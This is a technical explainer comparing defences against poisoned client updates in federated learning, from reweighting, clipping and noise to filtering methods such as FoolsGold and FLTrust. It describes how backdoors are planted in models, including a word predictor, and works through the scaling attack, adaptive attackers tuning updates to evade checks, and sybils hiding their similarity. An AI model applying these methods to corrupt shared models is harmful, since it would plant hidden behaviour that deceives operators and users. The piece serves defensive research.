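# Influence reduction versus filtering as defences against poisoned model updates

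## Federated learning and poisoned updates

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each owner, or client, might be a phone, a hospital or a company. A central server sends every participating client a copy of the current model. The client trains that copy on its own data and sends back only the change, called an update, and the server averages the updates into a new shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google proposed the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, where the most useful data, such as what people type and which photos they keep, are private.

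Federated learning keeps the raw data with the clients, so the server receives changes to a model but cannot see the data behind them. Whoever controls a client can send back a poisoned update, one that damages the model or plants hidden behaviour in it. Researchers disagree about whether the server should keep a suspicious update and limit its effect, or discard it. The argument for discarding it is that a poisoned update still does some harm when given a smaller weight. How much harm it does, and whether that matters, depends first on the arithmetic of a single training round.

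### One training round

The server holds a global model G, which is just a long list of numbers (the model's parameters). It picks n clients and sends G to each of them. Client i trains on its own data, usually in several passes, ends up with a local model, and returns the difference between the local model and G. That difference is the update u_i. The server then computes

G' = G + (1/n) Σ u_i

and G' is the global model for the next round. Take a toy model with a single parameter, G = 2.0, and four clients that return +0.1, +0.2, 0.0 and +0.1. The average change is 0.1, so the new model is 2.1.

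The 1/n in this formula differs slightly from the original, in which McMahan and colleagues weight each client by its share of the training examples. A phone with 200 messages therefore counts twice as much as one with 100. Work on poisoning usually drops this weighting, because the server cannot count examples that never leave the client and has to accept whatever number the client reports. *Challenges and Approaches for Mitigating Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Shi, Wan and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack that exploits this. Suppose ten clients hold 100 examples each and one of them reports 9,100. Its weight in the average rises from 10% to 91%, even if it has not altered its update. Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023), in *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, give the risk of false counts as the reason for equal weights. Equal weights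 do not protect against an attacker who controls several clients.

### Where federated learning is in use

Phone keyboards were an early application of federated learning and still use it. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google trains the language models behind Gboard, its Android keyboard. In one run of the company's older system, for a Japanese model, 8.5 million devices contributed over 38 days, with 6,500 taking part in each of 3,000 rounds. That system used secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, so the server could not inspect or discard individual updates. In Google's new production system, phones upload encrypted training data, and secure hardware on the server side does the training. A compromised phone could presumably still upload false data, but it no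 longer has an update to tamper with.

Federated learning among hospitals involves far fewer participants. Four US cancer centres are running eight pilot projects on a shared platform, the Cancer AI Alliance. Fred Hutch (2026), one of the four, describes the same round, in which each centre trains the model behind its own firewall and a central location merges the results and sends back the updated model. Dana-Farber, another member, says the records cover over 1 million patients. The US National Cancer Institute (NCI) has a separate network. According to NCI's *Federated Learning*, it is paying four centres in 2026 to combine small add-on sets of weights that each has tuned locally for MedGemma, a medical language model.

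Open training of language models is probably the most exposed setting, since strangers supply the computing power. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report a 72-billion-parameter model that participants trained over the internet on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips could join without prior approval. The system combines heavily compressed updates using essentially the plain average above, but takes two precautions first. A validator scores submissions, partly by checking whether they improve the model on small batches of data, and selects which ones to include. The software then rescales the selected updates relative to their median length, so that an abnormally large one cannot dominate. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report a similar open run with 330 contributor nodes over 40 days, but each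 node held only part of an 8.6-billion-parameter model, so the simple round does not quite describe it.

### Kinds of poisoning

An attacker who controls a client can interfere with the data or with the update. In data poisoning, the attacker changes the training examples and then trains as normal. The standard example is label flipping, where the attacker might label every picture of a cat "dog". In model poisoning, the attacker alters the training procedure or edits the resulting update directly. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences, lists sign flipping among the simplest cases. The attacker computes an honest update, reverses its direction, and may scale it up to do more damage. Many attacks combine the two methods, using poisoned data to produce the bad behaviour and manipulating the update to get that behaviour into the global model.

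Attackers also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack is meant to make the model worse at everything. A backdoor makes the model give the attacker's chosen output only when the input contains a trigger, and leaves its ordinary behaviour unchanged. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, which introduced model poisoning, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) trained an image classifier to label green cars as birds, and a word predictor to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". These triggers are ordinary features of the input, so the attacker doesn't need to alter the input once the model is in use. Other backdoors use an artificial trigger, such as a small pattern of pixels.

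Researchers disagree about whether backdoors or untargeted attacks are more dangerous. Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), who review 50 papers on defences in *Decoding FL Defenses*, consider backdoors much weaker because they affect only a subset of inputs. Krauß and Dmitrienko consider backdoors the greater risk because they are harder to detect. The second view seems more relevant to leftover harm, because an operator will notice when a model performs badly, but a model with a faint backdoor can pass every ordinary test.

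Averaging alone gives some protection. If the attacker in the toy example replaces the fourth client and wants the parameter to be 3.0, the obvious update to send is +1.0. The other three clients still contribute 0.3 in total, so the average change is 1.3/4 and the new model is 2.325 instead of 3.0. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that averaging also cancels most of a lone backdoored update in real models, and that later rounds soon remove the rest.

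Their way round this was to scale the update. Say the attacker has trained a backdoored model X and wants G' to equal X. Solving the averaging formula for the attacker's own update gives

u_attacker = n(X − G) − Σ (honest updates).

The attacker does not know the honest updates, but near the end of training they are small and point in different directions, so their sum is close to zero. The attacker therefore only needs to send n(X − G), the desired change multiplied by the number of clients. This cancels the division by n that had protected the model. In the toy example, the attacker sends +4.0 and the new model is 3.075.

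In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the server's settings gave each update a weight of 1/100, so the attacker multiplied its update by 100. One malicious client in one round immediately raised the backdoor's success rate from zero to almost 100% without affecting ordinary accuracy. The success rate then declined gradually as honest updates overwrote the change. With repeated attacks on the image task, controlling 1% of the clients was as effective as data poisoning alone with 20%.

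It is unclear how realistic this attack is. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls replacing the whole model highly effective but less realistic in practical systems, and adds that a single attacker's backdoor may vanish over the rounds. An update 100 times its natural length is also very easy to spot if the server can see individual updates. Scaling is therefore best treated as the worst case for an undefended average, and most later attacks are designed to get a similar result with less conspicuous updates.

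### Measuring the damage

Two numbers measure the outcome of a backdoor attack. Main-task accuracy is the share of ordinary test inputs that the model handles correctly. Backdoor accuracy is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's chosen output, so a higher value means a more successful attack.

Suppose the test set has 1,000 ordinary images and 200 images of green cars, and the attacker wants the model to label green cars as birds. A model that classifies 920 of the ordinary images correctly and labels 180 of the green cars "bird" has 92% main-task accuracy and 90% backdoor accuracy. If a defence reduces these counts to 900 and 50, main-task accuracy falls to 90% and backdoor accuracy to 25%.

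Krauß and Dmitrienko count an attack as successful when backdoor accuracy exceeds 60%, so by their convention this attack has failed. The backdoor might still be useful to an attacker who can try the trigger repeatedly. However, a backdoor accuracy above zero does not always mean that a backdoor remains. In one test by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, a failed attack still registered 10% because a tenth of the images really were birds. Backdoor accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without the figure for a clean model.

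### What researchers assume about clients and attackers

Nearly all defences need some limit on how many clients are malicious, because without one the server has no obvious way to tell which group of updates is normal. The usual limit is an honest majority. Krauß and Dmitrienko, for instance, assume that more than half of the clients in every round are honest. Experiments often use a smaller malicious share, and Khan and colleagues describe 20% as a common benchmark. How plausible that share is depends on the number of clients. In a Gboard round of 6,500 devices, it would mean 1,300 compromised phones, which is a lot to assume, but in a consortium of four hospitals, a single malicious member is already 25%.

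Even if most clients are honest, some rounds may lack an honest majority. If 20 of 100 clients are malicious and the server picks ten at random each round, about one round in forty will include at least five malicious clients.

To be cautious, researchers usually assume the worst about an attacker's abilities. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (2025) gives a typical formal version, in which some clients are Byzantine, a term from distributed computing. These clients can send any update, know the whole system and can work together.

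An adaptive attacker is one who knows the defence and shapes updates to look ordinary to it. If the server rejects every update longer than some limit, the attacker can train a backdoored model freely and then scale the update to just that limit. Against subtler checks, Bagdasaryan and colleagues change what the malicious client optimises. It minimises

α · (error on the main task and the backdoor) + (1 − α) · (how abnormal the update looks),

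where α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about success relative to stealth. A good defence makes these two aims conflict, so that an update that passes is also too weak to be useful. Krauß and Dmitrienko extend the attack to several measures of abnormality at once, rescaling the penalties so that the training procedure does not neglect the small ones. Not every defence has faced opponents like this. About 40% of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed used simple attacks such as label flipping or random noise.

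Differences between honest clients also make poisoned updates harder to identify. Data are IID (independent and identically distributed) when every client's examples are in effect random draws from the same pool. Client data are usually non-IID, because people type in different languages and hospitals treat different patients. Honest updates therefore differ too, and a phone whose owner writes in a rare dialect may produce an update that looks as odd as a poisoned one. Learning from such clients is a major purpose of federated learning, and a server that accepts only typical updates defeats that purpose. Around half of the papers in the same review nevertheless tested their defences on IID data, where unusual updates are easier to find.

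A defence that discards updates can discard an honest one (a false positive) or admit a poisoned one (a false negative). Suppose 20 of 100 updates are poisoned and the server discards 25, of which 15 are poisoned. The ten false positives remove an eighth of the honest updates, and the five false negatives enter the average at full weight. Stricter settings usually reduce false negatives but increase false positives, and non-IID data make this trade-off worse.

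Influence reduction includes every update in the average but limits each one's effect, as the Covenant-72B software does when it rescales updates relative to their median length. Filtering detects suspicious updates and excludes them before averaging, which is closer to what that system's validator does.

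## Keeping every update or discarding some: the distinction

Influence reduction and filtering differ mainly in the weight that the server gives each update, so one formula can describe both. It extends the plain average slightly:

G' = G + Σ w_i T(u_i) + noise

Here w_i is client i's weight, and the weights normally add up to 1. T is a change the server makes to each update before adding it in, usually clipping, which shrinks any update longer than a set limit to that limit. Some servers also add noise, small random numbers that blur individual contributions. With equal weights and no clipping or noise, the result is the plain average.

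Influence reduction keeps every w_i above zero and limits the damage by reducing weights, using T or adding noise. Filtering sets w_i = 0 for each rejected client and usually weights the others equally, so if the server rejects r of n clients, each remaining client gets a weight of 1/(n − r).

The toy model again has G = 2.0. Three honest clients send +0.1, +0.2 and 0.0, and an attacker sends +1.0. The honest clients alone would move the model to 2.1.

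| Defence | Weights (attacker last) | New model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.325 |
| Reweighting | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 2.19 |
| Clipping to length 0.2 | 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 2.125 |
| Filtering, attacker rejected | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0 | 2.1 |
| Filtering, second client rejected by mistake | 1/3, 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 2.367 |

Reweighting and clipping both leave some of the attacker's influence on the model, and which leaves less depends on the settings. Filtering leaves none if the server rejects the attacker. If it rejects the second client instead, the result is worse than with no defence, because the attacker's weight rises from 1/4 to 1/3.

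A server can also combine several of these methods. FLAME, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues benchmark, uses every part of the formula by rejecting updates that point in unusual directions, clipping the rest to the median length and adding noise.

### Where the terms come from

Researchers were already dividing defences into two groups before these names became common. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2022) separates methods that evaluate the local updates from methods that change how the server aggregates them. *Close the Gate* (Rieger, Krauß and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a filtering defence called CrowdGuard and was published at the NDSS security conference in 2024, uses the terms "influence reduction" and "detection and filtering" in its introduction, in roughly the sense given above. Rieger and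 colleagues say that a sophisticated attacker can get round influence reduction, and that telling a poisoned update from an honest one trained on unusual data is difficult with filtering.

In their review of related work, they define influence reduction differently, as weakening a backdoor without identifying the poisoned models. This definition changes how to classify a method like Krum, which keeps the single update closest to its neighbours and discards the rest. Krum excludes updates, as filtering does, but it doesn't judge which clients are malicious. An update it discards may simply have been a little further from the others.

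Rieger and colleagues classify Krum both ways. They compare CrowdGuard with six existing defences, three from each family, but classify four of the six differently in the results and related-work sections. Krum and the coordinate-wise median (which takes the middle value of each parameter) are listed as filtering in the results and as influence reduction in the related work. The reverse is true of FoolsGold, which gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble each other, and of a method in which clients test one another's models. I think this inconsistency is more than carelessness, because excluding an update is different from identifying its sender.

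A year later, Krauß and Dmitrienko, who both worked on CrowdGuard, added a third class, "robust aggregation", in the paper that introduced their own filtering defence, MESAS. This class covers methods that replace the average with a statistic that is harder to skew. They count Krum and FoolsGold as filtering, which leaves clipping, noise and a few other methods as influence reduction. They argue that influence reduction and robust aggregation inevitably make the model worse at its ordinary task, whereas filtering preserves performance but can misjudge clients. "Inevitably" seems too strong, because Zhang and colleagues describe clipping as able to weaken a backdoor without harming overall performance, and a clipping limit that no honest update exceeds would change nothing in a round without an attack.

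*Celtibero* (Molina Coronado, 2024) keeps the two original classes from the CrowdGuard paper but assigns defences to them differently. It defines influence reduction as computing the global model with robust statistics so that poisoned updates have minimal effect, and includes Krum, the median and FoolsGold in this class. The paper's own defence, also called Celtibero, combines both classes. For each layer of the neural network, it sorts the updates into two clusters, discards the more suspicious one and takes the median of the rest. A client's update can therefore be discarded for one layer and still affect another.

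### Competing classifications

Khan and colleagues' scheme is the closest to the formula. They distinguish filtering, re-weighing and modification, which correspond roughly to zero weights, unequal weights and T. However, their "filtering" can also mean removing only part of an update, and their "modification" extends beyond aggregation. It includes Ditto, which changes how clients train, and FedRecover, which is applied after training to estimate what the model would have been without the poisoning.

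Zhang and colleagues instead divide defences by how they identify trustworthy updates. Robust aggregation uses general statistics such as medians and distances, while outlier detection looks for particular patterns, such as an update's direction or its history over several rounds. They define outlier detection as identifying and removing abnormal updates, but they also put centred clipping in this category, although it shortens updates that stray from the previous round's result without removing any.

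Other authors classify defences by when they act or by the kind of attack. *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoor attacks, places filtering before aggregation and robust aggregation during it. It also has classes for defences on the client and for repairs afterwards. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (2023) lists anomaly detection, robust aggregation and perturbation, such as added noise, as separate classes.

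*Hammer and Anvil* (2025) challenges the importance of the keep-or-discard distinction. It groups outlier detection with robust aggregation because both work against poisoned updates that deviate a lot from honest ones. For small deviations, it recommends removing the backdoor from the model instead. On this view, a poisoned update that looks nearly honest would be a problem whether the server filtered updates or limited their influence.

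The latest papers show little agreement on how to classify these defences. *FedSurrogate* (2026) puts defences that exclude updates in the same class as those that down-weight them. *When Does Trust Help?* (2026) calls Krum, trimmed mean, FoolsGold and FLTrust all "Byzantine-robust aggregators". The table compares five classifications. "Both" means the same paper uses both labels, and a dash means the paper does not clearly place the method in one of its main classes.

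| Method | Rieger and colleagues | Krauß and Dmitrienko | Molina Coronado | Khan and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | Both | Filtering | Influence reduction | Filtering | Robust aggregation |
| Coordinate-wise median | Both | Robust aggregation | Influence reduction | Filtering | Robust aggregation |
| Trimmed mean | Influence reduction | Robust aggregation | – | Filtering | Robust aggregation |
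| FoolsGold | Both | Filtering | Influence reduction | – | – |
| FLTrust | – | Filtering | – | Re-weighing | Outlier detection |
| Clipping | – | Influence reduction | – | Modification | Outlier detection (centred clipping) |

### What the weights show

Writing down the weights makes most of these disagreements easier to follow. Krum gives one client a weight of 1 and every other client 0, which is arithmetically an extreme form of filtering. In the comparison by Rieger and colleagues, nine of the 20 updates were poisoned. Krum discarded all 11 honest updates and eight of the poisoned ones. The update it kept was poisoned, and because that update had all the weight, the backdoor worked on 100% of triggered inputs.

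Trimmed mean doesn't fit the formula as written, because it drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter separately and averages the rest, so a client's weight can differ between parameters. Suppose five clients send updates to a model with two parameters, and the server drops one value at each end. A poisoned update with an extreme value for the first parameter and an ordinary one for the second gets a weight of 0 on the first and 1/3 on the second. This can reasonably be called filtering of individual values, but part of the poisoned update still enters the average.

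FLTrust is a weighting rule that sometimes filters. The server trains a reference update on a small clean dataset and weights each client's update by how closely its direction matches the reference. An update that points away from the reference gets a weight of zero. Krauß and Dmitrienko count a zero weight as a rejection when they measure how well FLTrust detects attackers. FLTrust can therefore filter one poisoned update and only down-weight another in the same round.

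BaFFLe aggregates all the updates, asks clients to test the resulting model, and discards the whole round if the model looks suspicious. Molina Coronado calls this influence reduction, as do Krauß and Dmitrienko. But discarding the round leaves the global model unchanged (G' = G), as if every client, including the honest ones, had a weight of zero.

### Learning which weights should be zero

The clearest link between the two families comes from *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, which turns the choice of weights into part of the training problem. Ordinary federated learning looks for a model θ that minimises

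Σ w_i f_i(θ),

where f_i(θ) is the model's error on client i's data and the weights are fixed. The method in this paper, FedLAW, chooses the weights and the model together. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to 1. In addition, no weight may exceed a cap t, and at most s clients may have a weight above zero. This last condition is the sparsity constraint.

Suppose there are ten clients and the server expects four to be malicious. It sets s = 6 and t = 1/6, so at most six clients can have nonzero weights, and no weight can exceed 1/6. The weights must sum to 1, and five clients could contribute only 5/6, so six clients must get exactly 1/6 each and the other four get zero. This is filtering with equal weights. The paper proves more generally that with n clients, b of them malicious, setting s = n − b and t = 1/(n − b) forces exactly b weights to zero.

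Other values of s and t give different defences. If s stays at 6 but the cap t rises to 1/4, the server still excludes at least four clients but can weight the others unequally. With s = 10 and t = 1/10, it has to use the plain average. With s = 10 and a higher cap, it can weight clients unequally and need not exclude any. Setting s = 1 and t = 1 gives all the weight to a single client, as Krum does, though FedLAW would choose that client differently.

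To choose the weights, the server makes a trial step with the current ones and sends the trial model to the clients. Each client returns its error on that model and a new update. The server then calculates a score for every client:

score = current weight + agreement − error,

with constants that set the size of the last two terms. Agreement measures how well the client's original update lines up with the weighted average of the new ones. The server keeps the s highest scores, sets the other weights to zero, and adjusts the remaining scores to the nearest weights that respect the cap and add up to 1.

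This requires an extra exchange with the clients in every round. It also relies on clients to report their own errors, and a malicious client can lie. The paper therefore suggests that the server first reject implausibly low errors. Its main guarantee also assumes that clipping keeps poisoned updates at most as long as the longest honest one. So FedLAW, too, uses several parts of the formula together.

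Besides defence, the unequal weights here can help when client data are non-IID. Removing some clients may then leave certain kinds of example underrepresented, and reweighting the remaining clients can compensate. The paper presents this as a break with existing methods, which it describes as removing malicious clients and then weighting the rest equally. That description fits many filters, but not FLTrust.

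In a test on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, 40% of 200 clients flipped their labels. FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy. The best competing defence, Bulyan, which combines a Krum-style selection with averaging close to the median, reached 62.2%. This comparison does not separate the gain from excluding the right clients from the gain from using unequal weights. In runs with ten clients, four of them malicious, FedLAW learned to suppress the malicious clients' weights.

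The sparsity constraint fixes how many clients the server excludes, but it doesn't guarantee that those clients are the attackers. The server also has to estimate the number of attackers. Suppose it expects two among the ten clients and sets s = 8 and t = 1/8. If there are really four, at least two poisoned updates remain, each with a weight of 1/8, which is more than the 1/10 it would have had in a plain average.

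### Zero weight and identification

We learn little about a defence from the label "influence reduction" or "filtering", so it is more useful to ask whether a poisoned update's weight can reach exactly zero and whether the server identifies the client that sent it.

If the server gives a whole update zero weight, the update contributes nothing to the model in that round, whatever its size or design. If the weight is small but not zero, the contribution depends on what the attacker sent and whether the server also clipped it. For trimmed mean and Celtibero, we have to check the weight for each parameter or layer.

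Rieger and colleagues object that influence reduction never identifies the malicious clients, so the server cannot ban them. Those clients can attack again every round, and the defence has to succeed every time. The objection applies equally to Krum, which gives most clients zero weight without identifying any as malicious. FLDetector, one of the defences that Khan and colleagues examine, does identify malicious clients, by comparing each client's updates with predictions based on earlier rounds. Once it finds one, the server removes that client and restarts training. This requires the same clients to come back regularly, which is realistic for a group of hospitals but much less so for millions of phones, where the server may not see the same device again for a long time.

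## How influence reduction works

The main ways to limit the influence of updates without rejecting any client are reweighting, clipping, added noise, and the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean. All rely on some assumption about how poisoned updates differ from honest ones, and most reduce accuracy somewhat even when nobody attacks.

### Reweighting clients that resemble each other

FoolsGold, an early weighting defence, is designed to stop an attacker who joins under many false identities, known as sybils. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, show that an attacker needs few sybils. They trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding images of a single digit, and added malicious clients whose images of 1s were labelled 7. With one malicious client, the finished model classified 35.9% of 1s as 7s. With two, the figure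 rose to 96.2%, because only one honest client held any correctly labelled 1s.

The defence assumes that sybils with a common goal push the model in similar directions, while honest clients with different data do not. The server measures this with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two updates and ignores their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching values in the two updates, and ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared values. Cosine similarity is 1 for updates that point in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular updates and −1 for updates that point in opposite directions.

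In the full design of FoolsGold, the server adds up each client's updates over all rounds so far and compares these totals for every pair of clients. It uses totals because a single update contains a lot of random variation. Each client's starting weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.2 to an honest client. The sybils start with a weight of 0.05. The honest client would start with 0.8, but FoolsGold has a "pardoning" step for clients that happen to resemble a sybil. This step multiplies the honest client's similarity by 0.2/0.95, the ratio of the two clients' highest similarities, which raises its weight to 0.96.

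The server then divides all the weights by the largest, which gives 0.05 for the sybils and 1 for the honest client. Finally, it replaces each weight a with

κ (ln(a / (1 − a)) + 0.5)

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. The constant κ controls how sharply the rule separates high weights from low ones. At κ = 1, the setting in the main experiments, any weight below about 0.38 becomes 0 and any weight above about 0.62 becomes 1. The sybils therefore get exactly zero. If their similarity had been only 0.6, each would have kept a weight of 0.21. FoolsGold is thus much closer to a filter than most weighting methods, and sybils keep a partial weight only within a fairly narrow band of similarity.

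FoolsGold limits the influence an attacker gains by adding more clients. It still worked when 990 sybils joined ten honest clients, but it did worst against a lone attacker, because there were no other attackers with similar updates. Fung and colleagues recommend combining it with a defence against small numbers of attackers. Sybils can also try to hide their similarity. One adds random noise to its update and another subtracts the same noise, so the two updates look different, but the noise cancels when the server adds them up.

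Even without an attack, the rescaling step guarantees full weight to only one client, so honest clients with similar data, such as two hospitals with nearly identical patients, could lose influence. In the experiments, random variation in training kept honest clients distinguishable even when they all drew from the same data, but FoolsGold did penalise an honest client by mistake in one test with a lone attacker. Comparing every pair of clients also takes a lot of computation when there are many of them. A Gboard round of 6,500 phones would need about 21 million comparisons.

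### Reweighting against a trusted update

FLTrust compares each client with the server's own reference update, u₀, instead of with other clients. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server compute u₀ afresh in every round from its clean dataset, which by default holds only 100 examples. The server gives client i a trust score

s_i = max(0, cos(u_i, u₀)),

rescales u_i to the length of u₀, and averages the rescaled updates in proportion to their scores:

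G' = G + Σ s_i (‖u₀‖ / ‖u_i‖) u_i / Σ s_i

Suppose four clients have similarities of 0.8, 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2. The negative similarity counts as zero, so the scores add up to 1.3 and the weights are about 61.5%, 30.8%, 7.7% and 0. A poisoned update with a similarity of 0.1 gets a weight of 7.7%, compared with 25% under equal weights. Because of the rescaling, no matter how long the update was originally, it cannot move the model by more than 7.7% of the length of the server's own update.

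Both the rescaling and the floor at zero are necessary. Cao and colleagues removed them one at a time in a test on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Without rescaling, an attacker who scaled up its updates raised the model's error rate to 94%, compared with 5% for the full method. Without the floor, the error rate was 28% even with no attack and at least 90% with one. Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues do this deliberately because they consider short updates more likely to be honest, but a malicious client can send a short update too.

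Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026), in *Federated Art Chase*, tested FLTrust by training the final layer of a sketch classifier with ten clients, three of which tried to plant a backdoor. When the server weighted clients by their number of examples, the three attackers had 34.3% of the total weight, and backdoor accuracy reached 21.87%. FLTrust cut their share to 18.2% and backdoor accuracy to 1.76%, compared with 0.47% when there were no attackers. Part of the reduction in weight came from ignoring the number of examples, since equal weights would have given the attackers 30%.

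FLTrust excluded no clients in this test. All ten had positive scores in every round, because 80% of each malicious client's data was clean and its update mostly agreed with the server's. The score measures the direction of the whole update, so FLTrust admitted the backdoor along with much useful training. But the backdoor weakened by much more than the attackers' weight did, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute partly to the rescaling that shortened malicious updates. An 18% weight therefore need not mean 18% of the original harm. With five malicious clients, backdoor accuracy was 4.02% and still rising slowly when training stopped after 50 rounds.

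FLTrust depends on the server's dataset being clean and reasonably similar to the clients' data. In *FAROS*, which introduces a filtering defence, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) object that keeping such a dataset on the server conflicts with the privacy aims of federated learning and is difficult in practice. That seems right for hospital records, but it is less convincing when a company has already trained the model on its own data, as Perifanis and Pavlidis did, and can keep some of it. In their test without an attack, FLTrust was about as accurate as ordinary averaging (97.62% compared with 97.64%).

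### Learning trust over several rounds

Some newer methods use more kinds of evidence and accumulate it over time. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks*, Palit (2025) gives every client a trust score between 0 and 1 and multiplies the client's weight by it. The server uses each update's direction, length and effect on accuracy in a small validation set to revise its estimate of whether the client is malicious. A small neural network that learns by trial and error then raises, lowers or holds each client's score.

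The underlying rule changes scores by multiplication:

new score = old score × (1 − λ · anomaly + η · contribution quality)

The constants λ and η set how strongly the server reacts to bad and good behaviour. If a client loses 10% of its score every round, the score falls from 1 to 0.35 after ten rounds and to 0.005 after fifty, so the client's influence becomes negligible but never reaches zero.

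Palit tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, half of them taking part in each round and 20% of the participants malicious. The model reached 61.48% main-task accuracy, but backdoor accuracy was 41.35%. The server was barely better than chance at telling malicious clients from honest ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.531, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect detection. The high backdoor accuracy is therefore weak evidence against reweighting, because a filter using the same information would also have admitted many attackers and discarded many honest clients.

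*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) likewise proposes down-weighting clients instead of excluding them. Its method, FL-LTD, looks for unusual trends in clients' losses (their errors during training), so the server does not have to inspect the updates.

### Clipping

With clipping, the server doesn't need to judge which clients are suspicious. It replaces every update u with

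u / max(1, ‖u‖ / M),

where M is the longest permitted length. If M = 2, the update (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2 and the same direction. The update (0.6, 0.8) has length 1 and stays as it is. With n equally weighted clients, one attacker can move the model by at most M/n in a round, and m attackers can move it by at most mM/n.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) introduce clipping by first considering a filter, where the server ignores any update longer than a limit M. An adaptive attacker keeps its updates within the limit, so the filter lets through as much of that attacker's poison as clipping does.

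The limit M should be large enough to leave most honest updates unchanged and small enough to make a poisoned one ineffective. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 clients per round. In every round, one attacker tried to make the model read certain people's 7s as 1s. In most rounds, 90% of the honest updates were shorter than 2. A limit of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no effect on main-task accuracy, but a limit of 5 did not. With each limit divided by 30 clients, the attacker could move the model by up to about 0.1 or 0.17 per round, so a fairly small change in M determined whether the attack worked. The paper gives no general method for choosing M.

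A fixed M also becomes looser during training, because honest updates usually get shorter as the model improves. FLAME avoids this problem by using the median length in each round as the limit. Attackers cannot push the median outside the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest. However, the server shortens about half of the updates in every round, even when nobody attacks. This reduces the influence of the clients that sent the longer updates, who may well be the ones with unusual data.

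Clipping protects a model only if an update has to be long to do serious harm. It doesn't change an update's direction, so a harmful update of ordinary length passes unchanged. Centred clipping, one of the defences that Zhang and colleagues benchmark, partly addresses this by limiting each update's distance from the previous round's combined update. Suppose the previous result was (1, 0) and an attacker sends (−1, 0), which reverses it. Ordinary clipping with a limit of 1 leaves this update unchanged. Centred clipping with a limit of 0.5 changes it to (0.5, 0), which points in the same direction as the previous result. The method works only if that previous result came mostly from honest updates.

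### Adding noise

The server can add noise to counter the poison that clipping lets through. After combining the updates, it adds a random number to every parameter, usually drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The idea comes from differential privacy, which hides whether any one person's data affected a result, and noise that hides an honest client's contribution can also hide an attacker's.

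Suppose clipping limits an attacker to a shift of 0.1 in the direction that creates the backdoor. Noise with σ = 0.01 hardly affects that shift. With σ = 0.1, the noise is typically about as large as the shift, and it cancels or reverses the shift in about one round in six. Changes shared by many honest clients are more likely to survive the noise, because they add up to a combined shift that can be much larger than 0.1.

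The server doesn't know which direction the backdoor takes, however, so it has to add noise in all of them. In a model with 100,000 parameters, noise with σ = 0.1 has a total length of about 32 (0.1 times the square root of 100,000), whereas the longest update that the server allowed in the successful clipping experiment had a length of 3. Much of the noise may do little harm, but some of it changes parameters that the main task needs. Stronger noise therefore weakens both the backdoor and the model's ordinary knowledge. Unlike clipping, the noise does this damage in every round, whether or not anyone attacks, because the server keeps adding more.

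In the digit experiment, the limit of 5 failed on its own but weakened the backdoor once Sun and colleagues added a little noise, with little loss of main-task accuracy. (They give the amount as 0.025, described as the variance in the text but as the standard deviation in a figure label.) They call this "weak" differential privacy, since real privacy protection usually takes much more noise. Hu and colleagues consider damage to the main task often unavoidable with this approach. Both could be right, because recognising handwritten digits is an easy task that probably tolerates more noise than most.

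FLAME adapts both the clipping limit and the noise. Zhang and colleagues describe the noise level σ as proportional to the median length of the updates, so the server adds less noise as updates get shorter. Clipping and noise together can also support a formal guarantee of robustness.

### Median and trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analyse the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. Both methods handle each parameter separately, whereas the geometric median is a central point among whole updates.

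In a simple example, five clients each send a value for one parameter. Four are honest and send 0.00, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.20, which average 0.10. The fifth is malicious. The trimmed mean here drops the highest and lowest values.

| Attacker sends | Plain average | Median | Trimmed mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9.00 | 1.88 | 0.12 | 0.133 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| −9.00 | −1.72 | 0.08 | 0.067 |

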